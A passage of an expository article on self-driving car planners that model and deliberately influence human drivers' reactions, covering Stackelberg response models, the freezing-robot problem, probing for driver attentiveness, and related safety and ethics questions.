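# Autonomous vehicles that influence human road users: planning methods, safety and ethics

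## How one road user's movements change another's

An autonomous vehicle, or self-driving car, steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driver, on roads where most other drivers are human. Those drivers react to what the car does, and engineers can write its software to account for their reactions. For example, at a four-way stop, every approach has a stop sign and whoever arrives first goes first. A human-driven car and an autonomous one arrive together, so it is unclear who should go first. The autonomous car backs up slightly, and the human driver takes this as a signal to cross.

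Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built the software that produced this manoeuvre in a driving simulator. The software had a goal that included the human going first. It predicted how the human would react to each action the car might take, then searched for the action that best met the goal. The best option it found was to reverse a little, although nobody had programmed a rule that reversing means "after you". To the human driver, reversing worked as an implicit signal, a message carried by the vehicle's movement. Slowing early for a pedestrian and inching forward at a junction are also implicit signals.

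### What the car does between seeing and moving

A self-driving car repeats the same cycle many times a second. It perceives its surroundings by using sensor readings to estimate the position, speed and heading of each nearby road user, along with the edges of the road and the lanes. It then predicts where each road user will be over the next few seconds, and plans by comparing the combinations of steering and acceleration open to the car and picking one. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, Sadigh's (2017) doctoral thesis at Berkeley, describes the usual arrangement, in which the software plans a short stretch of time ahead, carries out only the first step, discards the rest and plans again from new measurements.

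The planner chooses the car's next movements by scoring the options with a formula called the reward function. A typical reward function adds points for making progress and subtracts points for coming close to another car or straying towards the edge of the road. Engineers set the weight of each term themselves or fit the weights to recorded driving. Putting more weight on progress makes the same car pushier. Another driver's lost time doesn't affect the score unless someone has included it in the formula.

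In the older form of this design, information flows one way, from prediction to planning. The software forecasts each person's path and then plans a route around all the forecasts, in effect treating people as moving obstacles. *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017), a paper on robots in crowds, attributes this "predict-then-act" architecture to nearly every study before 2010 of robots moving among people, going back to the museum guide robots of the 1990s. Sadigh (2020), in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, called treating people as moving obstacles the common assumption in the autonomous driving industry. That is one researcher's view, now several years old, of companies that publish little about their planners.

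Engineers had decent reasons to assume that people's paths do not depend on the car. The assumption reduces computation, because the software can forecast each person's path once and keep that forecast fixed while it plans. If people's paths do depend on the car, every candidate plan needs its own forecast. If people are also guessing what the car will do, the problem becomes a game between them and the car, which Sadigh's thesis describes as requiring too much computation to solve, even in simplified versions. The assumption also leads to cautious driving, since a plan that keeps clear of everyone's forecast path does not need anyone to make way. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, concede that cars built this way are physically safe, but object that they drive defensively and that other people find their behaviour hard to interpret.

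### The freezing robot

Defensive driving can become so extreme that the car stops moving. Suppose a robot car on a motorway slip road has to join a lane where cars travel at 20 metres per second with 30-metre gaps between them. Its planner accepts only gaps of at least 45 metres, which allows five for the car itself and 20 at each end. The planner predicts that every car in the lane will hold its speed, so it expects every gap to stay at 30 metres, and waiting scores better than any merge. Each new set of measurements leads to the same forecast and the same choice. When the slip road ends, the car has to stop, and it then needs an even longer gap because it must join from a standstill. It will wait there for as long as the traffic stays this dense.

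A human driver would have started to edge across. The driver behind the gap might then have slowed to 17 metres per second, which would have widened the gap by 15 metres over five seconds, to 45 metres. The car could get this extra space only by starting to move into the gap first.

In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described the same failure in robots that move through crowds and called it the "freezing robot" problem. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner rates every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

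Software that extrapolates from a walker's present speed becomes less certain the further ahead it looks, until the area where that person might be fills the corridor. Many researchers therefore tried to make the forecasts more precise or cap their spread. Trautman and Krause argued that this uncertainty is not the underlying cause of robots freezing in crowds, and *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) sets out the argument in full.

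In Trautman's formulation, the planner is first given the exact path each person will take, which no real planner has. Each path the robot might take has a cost, made up of its length plus penalties for hitting anyone. Because the people's paths are fixed, the robot can use only the floor they leave free. As more people enter the same area, the free space shrinks and the cost of even the best path rises without limit. Putting the uncertainty back in cannot help, because it only spreads the places where somebody might be over more of the floor. Better forecasts therefore let the robot cope with a somewhat denser crowd, but past that density it still freezes.

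In this argument, "exact knowledge" means only knowing exactly what people would do if the robot made no difference to them. An exact forecast of what they really do would include them stepping aside, so the space would not fill up in the same way. I think the most useful way to read the result is that the problem comes from leaving the robot out of the forecast, and that more precise predictions about people on their own would not fix it.

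Even a small crowd can cause this problem. In Trautman's simplest case, a few people walk shoulder to shoulder towards the robot. They would part for an oncoming pedestrian, but a robot that does not expect this has to go all the way round them. In one run in a cafeteria, such a robot drove into the wall while trying to make way for people who were passing between one another without trouble.

Trautman also tested the idea in 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall at peak hours. At densities near one person per square metre, a planner that expected people and robot to make room for each other did about as well as humans steering the robot by remote control. A planner that forecast each person separately behaved unsafely more than three times as often. These results are good evidence for cafeterias, but the figures apply less well to a car joining a motorway than the reasoning does. The robot was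 small and overhead cameras helped it track people, while a car joining a motorway has far less time to recover from a wrong guess.

The frozen planner lacks a response model, which predicts what a person will do given what the car does. With one, the planner on the slip road can score "start to move across" based on the traffic predicted after the driver behind has reacted.

A response model can also overestimate how readily people give way. Trautman rejected a model in which everybody yields to whatever path the robot takes, because the robot would behave as though it controlled the crowd, making it "obnoxious" and possibly dangerous. A car using such a model to merge from the slip road would cut into any gap, because it would predict that every driver will brake. Trautman's alternative treats the robot as a member of the crowd and predicts everyone's path together, including the robot's,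 so that nobody has automatic priority. The model initially assumes that people will cooperate. As the robot gets closer to somebody who is not making room, its observations outweigh that assumption and it steers around them.

### By-product, relied on, sought

A car with a response model can account for its influence on people when it plans, but a car without one still influences them. The slip road example can illustrate three distinct cases.

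Influence is a *by-product* when the car changes what people do without planning for it. For example, a car whose planner requires a gap of at least 45 metres might merge into a 50-metre gap, and the driver behind might ease off the accelerator for comfort. She slows because of the car, but the plan did not depend on this, and the merge would have worked if she had kept her speed.

A planner *relies on* influence when its plan works only if another road user changes their behaviour. For example, a planner may start a merge into a 30-metre gap because its response model predicts that the driver behind will ease off once the car begins to move over. If that driver is looking at a phone, the gap does not widen. The planner therefore needs a fallback plan, a manoeuvre the car can still carry out safely if the person does not respond as predicted.

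Influence is *sought* when the reward function includes an effect term, which rewards the change in behaviour itself. Sadigh's thesis gives an example from a simulated highway, with a robot car and a human-driven car in neighbouring lanes. Under an ordinary reward for speed and for avoiding collisions, the human drove on undisturbed. Sadigh then added a term that penalised the human's speed, and the planner moved the robot car in front of the human so that the human would brake. On the slip road, a car with such a term might pass up an empty stretch of lane to cut in ahead of somebody. Influence was also sought at the four-way stop, but it was much friendlier there because the term rewarded the human going first.

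All three merges can look the same from the next lane, but they differ in the software, and two checks will usually tell them apart. The first is whether the plan still works if the person does not react. If it fails, the car was relying on the reaction. The second is whether the car still makes the same move after the effect term is deleted. If it does not, the car was seeking to influence the person.

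Sadigh and colleagues list two reasons their planner merges in front of a human, to slow the human down or to reach its own goal faster. The second requires no effect term. A planner that scores only its own progress will cut in whenever that saves time, if its response model predicts that the human will brake. By the definitions above, this is influence relied on, but the other driver has to brake either way. The absence of effect terms in a car's reward function therefore does not show that the car leaves other people alone.

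Human drivers do all three. A driver pulling out of a parking space may slow somebody down, often without noticing. A driver joining a motorway at rush hour relies on others to make room, because a fully clear gap may not come for a long time. A driver who is being tailgated may touch the brakes purely to make the car behind drop back, and a driver at a junction may hang back so that another will go. People also probe, which means acting on a person to learn from the reaction what that person is like or wants. Sadigh's thesis describes a driver who nudges towards the next lane to learn whether the person there tends to let others in. All of this is ordinary driving, but whether a company may program a car to do the same is a separate question.

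A planner's settings can affect many more people than one driver's habits, because they run in every car of a fleet. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has offered driverless rides in San Francisco since 2022 and in Los Angeles since 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). By early December 2026 it had 4,000 vehicles in 15 US cities, and its competitor Motional had just removed the human supervisors from its cars in Las Vegas, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*. Waymo completed about 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to state regulator data cited by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. China's largest operator is Baidu's Apollo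 Go, The Straits Times reported in November in *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. Baidu and its rival Pony.ai both operate in Beijing's Yizhuang district, where passengers ride with the driver's seat empty, according to the state-run Global Times' *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem*. In London, Apollo Go's cars still carried safety staff in October, and driverless rides were planned for 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Lyft and Baidu Target 2027 for Apollo Go Robotaxi Rides in London* (2026). Waymo had aimed to open in London in September but had no permit by the middle of that month, Popa (2026) found in *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city this month*.

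## How a planner builds a person's response into its choice of action

The planner on the slip road can score "start to move across" only if it forecasts how people will respond to each plan it considers. Sadigh and colleagues published a method for this in 2016, and the third chapter of Sadigh's thesis derives it step by step. Researchers have since replaced most of the method's parts, but later planners are easiest to understand as modified versions of it.

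### Driving as a two-player game

The thesis starts with one autonomous car and one human driver. The state x consists of the position, heading and speed of both vehicles. At each time step, the car and the driver each choose a steering angle and an acceleration, and their choices together produce the next state. Each has a separate reward function that depends on what both do, since a collision is bad for both. This is a two-player game with incomplete information, because neither side knows the other's reward function.

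A full solution would be a pair of strategies in Nash equilibrium, which means that neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. According to the thesis, there was no known method for computing one when steering and acceleration vary continuously. A game can also have several equilibria. At a four-way stop, "the human goes first" and "the car goes first" can both be stable, and the planner cannot tell from the mathematics which one the human has in mind. People also do not seem to solve games while they drive. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) likewise says that drivers do not reason with unlimited strategic depth.

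A planner can save computation by assuming that the person and the robot want the same thing. It can then compute a single joint plan, as if it controlled both of them. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) reports that this worked well in an online route-finding puzzle with 234 participants, provided that the robot recomputed the joint plan whenever the person departed from it. But drivers have their own destinations and compete for the same stretch of road, so the 2016 method needed a model in which the person and the robot have different rewards.

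### A leader and a follower

The method makes the car the leader and the human the follower. The car commits to a short plan, and the human treats that plan as fixed and does whatever is best for her. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. It avoids what *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) describes as an infinite regress, in which the car's best plan depends on the human's, which in turn depends on the car's.

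To derive this model, the thesis first assumes that the human guesses the car's plan from its recent movements and responds to that guess. It then replaces the guess with the car's actual plan, on the grounds that a driver can extrapolate those movements correctly over a short enough time.

Let c stand for the car's planned controls over the next few steps and h for the human's. Let R(x, c, h) be the car's total reward over those steps and H(x, c, h) the human's. The model then has two parts:

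B(c) = the h that maximises H(x, c, h)

chosen plan = the c that maximises R(x, c, B(c))

The response model, B(c), gives the human's best response to plan c. The planner has to solve the human's optimisation problem before it can score each of its own candidate plans, so one optimisation is nested inside the other. Control engineers call such a system underactuated because, in this model, the planner can move the human's car only by moving its own, just as a crane operator can move a hanging load only by moving the crane.

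### The four-way stop with one number each

The four-way stop is a simple example if each side chooses only one number. The car backs up d metres, and the human driver then pulls forward u metres. Suppose her reward is −u²/2 + 0.8du. The first term penalises pulling forward, and the second rewards it more the further the car has backed up. For a given d, her reward peaks where its slope, −u + 0.8d, equals zero, so her best response is u = 0.8d.

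The car gains one point for each of the u metres she advances and loses d² points for reversing d metres, so its reward is u − d². Because she advances 0.8d metres in response, the reward becomes 0.8d − d², which is highest at d = 0.4. The car reverses 0.4 metres, she advances 0.32 metres, and the car's reward is 0.32 − 0.16 = 0.16.

A planner that forecasts her movement separately treats u as a fixed number. Reversing then only lowers the score, whatever the value of u, so the best choice is d = 0 and the car stays where it is. Only the planner with a response model reverses, although both have the same reward function.

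### Learning what the human driver values

The human's reward in that example is invented. For its simulated roads, the thesis estimates the reward with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain recorded behaviour.

The engineer first chooses the features that a driver might care about. Sadigh used five: distance from the road's edges, distance from the middle of the lane, speed relative to the limit, heading along the road, and closeness to the other car. The driver's reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the algorithm has to find the weights.

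The algorithm assumes that the driver is roughly but not perfectly rational. The probability of a manoeuvre is proportional to e raised to the power of its reward, so a driver choosing between two manoeuvres with rewards of 2 and 1 would pick the better one about 73% of the time. The algorithm adjusts the weights in the reward to make the driver's actual manoeuvres as probable as possible. A driver who gives up speed to stay far from other cars will end up with a heavy weight on distance from other cars and a light one on speed. Sadigh used a version that also works when the driver's choice was better than similar alternatives but not the best overall.

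The demonstrations came from a single driver in a simulator, surrounded by autonomous cars that followed precomputed routes and could not react to her. The recordings therefore show how one person drives around traffic she cannot influence, which suits the follower model but leaves out much of real driving.

The learning step also models the driver's choices as noisy, while the planning step uses only her best response. Sadigh lists planning with a range of possible responses as one of the next steps.

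### Searching for the plan

A real plan contains a steering and an acceleration value for every time step, so the planner cannot solve for the peak by hand. It starts from a candidate plan and improves it by following the gradient, which tells it how the reward would change if each control changed slightly. The gradient has two parts:

dR/dc = ∂R/∂c + (∂R/∂h)(dB/dc)

The first part is the direct effect of the car's own movement. The second is the indirect effect through the human, which is how much her movement affects the car's objective multiplied by how much the car's plan changes her movement.

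The factor dB/dc is the difficult one, because B(c) is the output of another optimisation and has no formula of its own. The thesis obtains it by implicit differentiation. At the human's best response, the slope of her reward with respect to h is zero. If the car alters its plan slightly, her best response has to shift by just enough to make the slope zero again. Differentiating that condition and solving for the shift gives:

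dB/dc = −(∂²H/∂h∂c) / (∂²H/∂h²)

The numerator measures how much the car's action changes the appeal to the driver of moving a little further. The denominator measures how sharply her reward falls away from its peak, so a driver with a very definite preference barely changes her action. At the four-way stop, the values are 0.8 and −1, which gives 0.8, the same as before. When a plan has many controls, multiplication by an inverse matrix replaces the division. The calculation requires a smooth reward function and a best response that isn't constrained by a hard limit, such as full braking.

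The planner's gradient at the four-way stop is then 0.8 − 2d. At d = 0 it equals 0.8, so the search begins to reverse the car. If the planner omits the part of the gradient that comes from the human's response, the gradient is −2d, which is zero at d = 0, so the search stays there.

The thesis uses L-BFGS, a standard search routine, and describes the result as close to real time. The search is local, so it finds the best plan near its starting point. Merging ahead of another driver and merging behind them can both be good plans with bad ones in between, so a search that starts near one may never find the other.

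The planner repeats this search at every step to account for where the human has actually gone. This version of the method learns the human's reward function beforehand and keeps it fixed during replanning, so if the planner wrongly predicts that she will brake, it may predict the same thing at the next step.

### Rewarding the car for an effect on somebody

Sadigh tested the planner with two kinds of reward. The control version, like the reward learned from the human driver, encouraged avoiding collisions, keeping to the road and making good speed. The experimental version added an effect term, which was different in each of the three designed scenarios.

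The car pulled in front of the human because its reward included a term that subtracted the square of her speed. Squaring means that the car gains more from slowing a faster driver by the same amount. Before weighting, slowing her from 20 to 19 metres per second adds 39 units to the reward, while slowing her from 10 to 9 adds only 19.

In the lane-change scenario, the autonomous car started ahead of the human in the same lane, and the effect term rewarded the car based on her sideways position, favoring either left or right. Although nothing in the software described blocking, the planner placed the car across two lanes. The learned model of her reward penalized being close to another car and favored speed, so the remaining lane scored highest for her.

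At the four-way stop, the term rewarded the human for crossing first. Dragan explains that reversing helped because it made it safer for the human to go. The learned collision penalty stretches along the direction the car is pointing, so a car at a stop line extends some of that penalty into the junction, and reversing pulls it back. The response model predicts the human's response correctly, although it leaves out the possibility that the human reads the movement as a signal. In a simulator, drivers' behavior shifted in the intended direction in all three scenarios.

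As the lane-change case shows, an engineer can put any measurable feature of the human's driving into the formula, and the planner will search in the same way for actions that would bring it about. The formula for a car that gives way differs by only one term from the formula for a car that obstructs somebody.

### Influence without an effect term

Sadigh also rewarded the car only for reaching a destination quickly, with no target for the human's behavior. In a lane-change example from a poster by Sadigh and colleagues, a planner that treats the human driver as a moving obstacle merges behind her, while one that models her response merges ahead because it predicts that she will brake. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* reports this gain in efficiency separately from the experiments that gave the car a target for the human's behavior.

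A second example shows the source of the extra boldness. A car at a junction inches forward m metres, and the other driver holds back by half that distance, g = 0.5m. The car's reward is m − (m − g)², its progress minus a penalty for taking space that she does not give up. The car gets no separate reward for making her hold back.

If the planner assumes that she will not react, g is zero, the reward is m − m², and the car moves half a metre. If it includes her response, the reward is m − 0.25m², and the car moves two metres while she holds back one. The second plan relies on the car's influence over her, scoring 1 if she holds back and −2 if she doesn't. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* acknowledges that optimising the car's reward "can implicitly *manipulate*" what the human does.

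### Testing the assumptions

The model assumes that the human foresees the car's plan. This is reasonable over half a second, because a person can predict most of what the car could do in that time from its current motion. But an overtaking manoeuvre takes several seconds, and nobody can tell at the start how it will end. A longer planning horizon therefore makes the planner more useful, by letting it plan manoeuvres such as overtaking, but makes its model of the human less accurate.

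The follower also never resists the car's plan. A real driver who sees a car drifting towards her lane may accelerate to close the gap, hoping the car will give up. The leader-follower model assumes that she treats the car's plan as fixed, so bluffing would gain her nothing and the planner will not predict it. The thesis concedes that the model would fail in adversarial situations but argues that it is good enough for everyday ones.

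A single reward function for everyone is harder to defend. Suppose the driver at the four-way stop responds with u = 0.4d, half as strongly as the planner believes. The car still backs up 0.4 metres, she pulls forward 0.16, and the car scores zero, the same as if it had stayed put. If she is looking at her phone and does not move, the car scores −0.16. In this example, the response model improves the car's score only if the driver responds more than half as strongly as the model predicts. Dragan notes that some drivers are more aggressive than others and some are not paying attention. The Berkeley group's later work estimates such differences during the encounter, partly by probing.

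*Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), another survey, calls the follower model the main burden in this type of planning and adds response delay to what that model must capture. In the 2016 model, the human's controls respond to the car's within the same plan, with no time allowed for her to notice and move her foot. At 20 metres per second, a driver who needs one second to react travels 20 metres before responding.

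Finally, the method allows for only one human. Sadigh considers this an even bigger limitation than the simple simulator, and not just a matter of computing power. When a car merges, the driver behind may brake, and the next driver back then has to respond. It is not obvious who leads and who follows in that chain. In *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Wan and colleagues (2025) deal with part of the problem by having the car build a graph of who affects whom and include only a limited number of road users as players. In their simulated junction, this needed far less computation than a game with everybody and led to less needless waiting than treating each pair of vehicles separately, but it still depends on choosing the right players.

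### Planning five seconds ahead

In *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018) tried to correct the assumption about foresight. Their co-authors included Sadigh and Dragan, who had helped build the original planner.

Their design splits the work between two layers. The upper layer plans five seconds ahead in half-second steps, using a simplified description of the road: the distance between the two cars along it, their relative speed, and each car's position across the lanes. At every step, the human responds to what the autonomous car is doing at that moment, because she cannot see its plan. Each of her possible responses has a probability, as in the learning method above, so she may still make a worse choice. The algorithm works backwards from the end of the five seconds, calculating how good each situation is for each side if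 both continue sensibly from there. Fisac and colleagues computed these values in advance and stored them in a table, which in one version covers a grid of 226,800 situations.

The lower layer plans half a second ahead with a realistic model of steering and acceleration. It adds the stored value of the situation in which a plan would end to that plan's score. The car can therefore make a move that has no benefit within half a second, such as changing lanes to begin overtaking, if the resulting situation has a high enough stored value.

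Fisac and colleagues compared the two-layer planner with its short-sighted lower layer alone on a simulated two-lane highway with a simulated human driver. When the car began behind the human in the neighbouring lane, the lower layer alone passed her but never merged. Both versions of the two-layer planner passed her and merged in front.

To check whether a longer planning horizon alone could explain the improvement, they extended the single-layer planner to two seconds and restarted its search from several different trajectories, which made it too slow for real driving. The car still failed to overtake. It had to brake abruptly behind a human driver who held a steady 24 metres per second, because at each step the planner predicted that she would accelerate as hard as possible over the next second. She never did, and replanning repeated the mistake. This supports their diagnosis that the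 fault lay in the planner's assumption about what the human could foresee.

They also tried putting the factor dB/dc, the human's predicted response to each small change in the car's plan, back into the lower layer. In the difficult merge, the car moved across before it had passed the human, and the two collided. In some other situations the factor made no difference. It also took a lot of computation, so they left it out. Instead, the planner holds the human's predicted path fixed while it improves the car's plan, then updates the predicted path and repeats.

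The inching example shows why alternation produces milder driving. If the planner takes g as given, its best move is m = g + 0.5, and her best reply is g = 0.5m. The two settle at m = 1, so the car inches forward one metre, compared with two when it exploits her response in full and half a metre when it ignores her. At the four-way stop, though, alternation never leads the car to reverse, because reversing only lowers the car's score for any fixed movement by the human. In Fisac's design, the upper layer still accounts for influence, so the car keeps some of it.

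Fisac and colleagues correctly point out that solving the game does not by itself make a car aggressive, since its behaviour depends on the objective the designer sets. But the collision in their simulations occurred without any change of objective, so the way a planner represents a person's response can be enough to make the same goal produce dangerous driving. The evidence comes from a handful of simulated manoeuvres against one kind of simulated driver, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

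The same simulations produced tailgating. The car's reward included a target speed slightly above the human driver's and a preference for being ahead of her, but no term for which lane she was in. In one version, the car closed in from behind because the upper layer predicted that she would have an incentive to change lanes and let it pass. If she stayed in her lane, the car went around her. The car overtook when the parameter for the planner's confidence in its model of the human was set to 1, but remained behind when it was below 0.3.

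### Planners with learned predictors

Later game-theoretic work has made the calculations faster. The 2026 traffic survey highlights iLQGames, a solver that computes Nash equilibrium strategies in real time and lets each side keep reacting as the situation changes. The choice between a Nash and a leader-follower model is still open, and *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) evaluates junction controllers of both kinds, with the amount of computation they need as an important measure.

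The larger change is in the response model, where several planners from 2025 and 2026 replace the hand-picked features with a neural network trained on recorded traffic to predict how vehicles move. The planner gives the network a candidate plan for the car, and the network predicts what everyone else will do if the car follows it.

*INTERACT* (2026) uses a large network to make one forecast of the human's response to each of several candidate plans, called anchors. Each anchor represents an intention, such as taking a gap or waiting for the next one. The planner then tries variations on each anchor to improve it, with a penalty for straying too far, because the forecast applies only to plans close to that anchor. It keeps the forecast fixed during this search, which avoids the many network calls needed to recalculate the response as the plan changes, as the 2016 planner did. Starting from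 several anchors also makes the search less likely to settle near a poor plan.

A planner can also forecast a range of possible reactions. In *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026) sample many reactions to each candidate action and score the action on its expected cost and its risk of collision. A merge that works if the other driver brakes but fails badly if she doesn't will score poorly when both reactions are likely. In their simulations, this method was safer and more efficient than forecasting first and planning afterwards. It partly addresses the problem of planning with uncertain responses, which Sadigh had left for later.

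*Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines a learned predictor with the alternating method. The predictor first lists possible paths for each nearby road user, with a probability for each path, without considering what the autonomous car will do. A separate program proposes paths for the car. The planner then takes each road user in turn, including the car, and adjusts the weights of its paths according to how well they fit with everyone else's likely paths. A path scores lower for collisions and close passes and higher for progress and comfort. After a fixed number of rounds, the weights approximate a Nash equilibrium.

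A confidence value for each person determines how far each round can shift the weights. The planner compares the person's observed movement with two forecasts, the original one and one that assumes she responds to others, and raises the value if the second fits better. A path with a reward of −1 keeps 37% of its weight when confidence is 1 and 90% when confidence is 0.1. If someone isn't responding as the game predicts, the planner stays close to the original forecast and drives more cautiously. The 2016 planner had no such way to detect that its model was failing.

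Distelzweig and colleagues report an 11% improvement over the best existing planners on a set of highly interactive lane changes, in a simulator built from real driving data. Their design keeps some older assumptions. It scores every road user's paths with the same kinds of terms, so differences between people enter mainly through the predictor's first list of paths and the confidence value. The alternating rounds change only the weights of paths already on that list, so they cannot add a path where a driver brakes to let the car in if the predictor never proposed it.

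Human drivers tend to merge when they can already see that the other person is making room. A network trained on recordings of those merges may treat the yielding as an effect of the merge, even though it began earlier, and so overestimate how readily people give way to a car that merges before they start making room.

It is hard to establish how much of this kind of planning runs in cars on public roads. Sadigh's remark about the industry in 2020 predates all of these learned planners. *Driving is a Game* has three co-authors who worked at Bosch's artificial intelligence centre, so at least one large company has published research on such planning, but a simulator result does not show what any company has put into a vehicle. Observing a car from outside helps little, because an inspector needs access to the planner to tell whether the car relied on influence or sought it.

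## Estimating how a particular person will respond

The 2016 planner used one reward function for every driver, although some drivers refuse to give way and others are not paying attention. The same driver may also behave differently ten minutes later. Later in Sadigh's thesis, the car therefore estimates the other driver's reward function during the encounter.

The car doesn't have time to search every possible reward function while driving, so it chooses from a short list of driver types. Sadigh's experiments used two types, attentive and distracted. She started from a reward function learned in the simulator and gave the distracted type a lower weight on avoiding collisions.

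### What one reaction reveals

To learn a reward function from recordings, Sadigh had assumed that drivers are noisily rational, with better actions exponentially more likely. The same model can also show which of several known reward functions best explains what a driver has just done. For a driver of type θ:

P(action | θ) = e^(reward of that action for θ) / (the sum of e^(reward) over all the actions open to the driver)

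Suppose the car nudges towards the next lane, and the driver there can either brake or hold her speed. If she is attentive, braking is worth 1.39 more to her than holding her speed. Since e^1.39 is about 4, she is four times as likely to brake as to hold her speed, so she brakes with probability 0.8. If she is distracted, she gives collisions so little weight that holding her speed is worth 1.39 more than braking, and she brakes with probability 0.2. The model never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, so one odd reaction cannot rule out either type of driver.

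With no evidence yet about whether the driver is attentive or distracted, the car gives each type a probability of 0.5. It nudges, and the driver brakes. The car then multiplies each type's probability by the chance that such a driver would have braked, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for attentive and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for distracted. Dividing both by their sum gives new probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. After a second nudge, the probability that she is attentive rises to 0.94 if she brakes again and falls back to 0.5 if she holds her speed.

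The accuracy of these figures depends on how the model scales rewards and lists actions. Doubling every reward keeps a driver's preferences in the same order but raises the attentive driver's predicted chance of braking from 80% to 94%, so engineers have to fit the scale of the rewards as well as their ranking. When braking and holding speed are equally good, the model gives each a probability of one half. If the software lists gentle braking and slightly firmer braking as separate actions, each as good as holding speed, the same driver's predicted chance of braking rises to two thirds.

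The update can also only divide probability among the types on the list. If the list contains only attentive and distracted drivers, an aggressive driver who has seen the car and refuses to give way will look distracted. Sounding the horn might help with a distracted driver but would probably do nothing for an aggressive one. Sadigh also assumes that a driver's type stays fixed whatever the car does. A nudge that makes a driver look up from a phone breaks that assumption, because it changes the type the car was trying to estimate.

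### Nudging in order to find out

A car that keeps to its own lane is slow to learn whether a nearby driver is attentive, because attentive and distracted drivers behave similarly on an open road. Suppose an attentive driver eases off slightly in a given second with probability 0.55, and a distracted one with probability 0.45. Seeing the driver ease off once raises the car's estimated probability that the driver is attentive from 0.5 to only 0.55. The car would need seven such observations in a row to reach the 0.8 that it got from one reaction to a nudge.

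Engineers measure the difference with entropy, the amount of uncertainty left in a belief:

H = −Σ b(θ) log₂ b(θ)

Here b(θ) is the probability of type θ, and the result is in bits. Two equally likely types have an entropy of 1 bit. However the driver reacts to a nudge, one type ends up with probability 0.8 and the other with 0.2, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. The nudge therefore gains 0.28 bits. A second of passive watching leaves probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 and gains about 0.007 bits, so the nudge is nearly forty times as informative.

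A planner that probes adds this expected gain to its reward:

reward = ordinary reward + λ × (entropy now − expected entropy after the reaction)

The weight λ sets how much ordinary reward the car will give up for one bit of information. If a nudge lowers the reward for comfort and safety margin by 0.1 points, the planner in this example will choose nudging over watching once λ exceeds about 0.37. Nudging yields less information as the belief becomes firmer. When the car assigns a 95% probability to the driver being attentive, another nudge gains 0.06 bits, and a planner with λ at 0.4 would not nudge her again.

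The information term favours situations in which different types of driver react differently, so it can lead the car to disturb people it would otherwise have driven past. It is not an effect term, because it does not favour braking over holding speed. Some probes help the other driver. In one of Sadigh's simulations, the car slowed and moved aside to test whether the driver beside it was trying to merge. She merged sooner than with a passive car, although the car's reward included nothing for helping her.

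One weakness of this design is that the car is rewarded for gathering information whether or not the information is useful. A car about to leave at the next exit gains nothing from knowing whether the driver alongside is attentive, but it is still rewarded for finding out. A planner that fully solved the underlying problem would probe only when the answer could improve its later choices. Solving that problem takes too much computation, and Sadigh does not claim that her method does so.

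Recent planners get closer by including the benefit of information when they optimise the whole manoeuvre, an approach known as dual control. *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026) gives the example of a car merging from a slip road when it is unclear whether an approaching driver is cautious or aggressive. At 0.8 seconds, the car speeds up to draw a reaction. This briefly takes it away from its preferred motion, but the planner predicts a larger benefit later from finding out whether to merge ahead or behind. The other driver yields, and the planner's estimate settles on "cautious".

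### Eight drivers and a phone game

Sadigh tested probing with eight licensed drivers, aged 21 to 26, in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In some runs she asked them to watch the road and avoid collisions, and in others to play a game on a mobile phone while driving. The autonomous car either updated its belief about the driver passively or was also rewarded for gaining information. Across three situations, the car could nudge towards the driver's lane on a highway, brake in front of the driver, or inch forward at a junction.

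Averaged over active and passive runs, the car's estimate of the probability that a driver was attentive was 0.66 for drivers watching the road and 0.34 for those playing the game. Probing moved the estimate further in the right direction for both groups. The recorded paths show that probing helped because the groups reacted to it differently. Attentive drivers kept a larger distance than distracted drivers when the car nudged or braked, and at the junction they slowed and let it go first. When the car did not probe, the two groups drove much more alike.

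The car also changed its behaviour as its belief about the driver changed. When the driver was distracted, it moved back into its lane on the highway, or braked less in front of her. At the junction it stopped and even backed up to make space. These responses came from the ordinary part of the reward, which still penalised collisions, and not from rules written for them.

That part of the reward was not enough to keep the car safe, however. Sadigh reports that the car sometimes came dangerously close to the human's vehicle, collided with it or left the road. The danger comes partly from the method itself. A nudge separates the two types of driver only because a distracted driver fails to react, so until the car has detected that failure, it is moving towards someone who may not be looking.

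The study is good evidence that probing can separate two groups of drivers in a simulator, but the task was easier than it would be on a real road. There were exactly two kinds of driver, the planner had a model of each, and the experimenter decided which kind each participant would be. A sample of eight people in their twenties also provides little evidence of how widely reactions to a nudge vary.

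### Probing first, then moving somebody over

In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023), an autonomous car used the result of a probe to decide whether to influence a human driver's choice of lane. The car drove ahead of the human-driven one in the outer lane of a simulated two-lane highway. The designers wanted fast drivers to move to the inner lane, so the car had to find out how fast the driver behind it would like to go.

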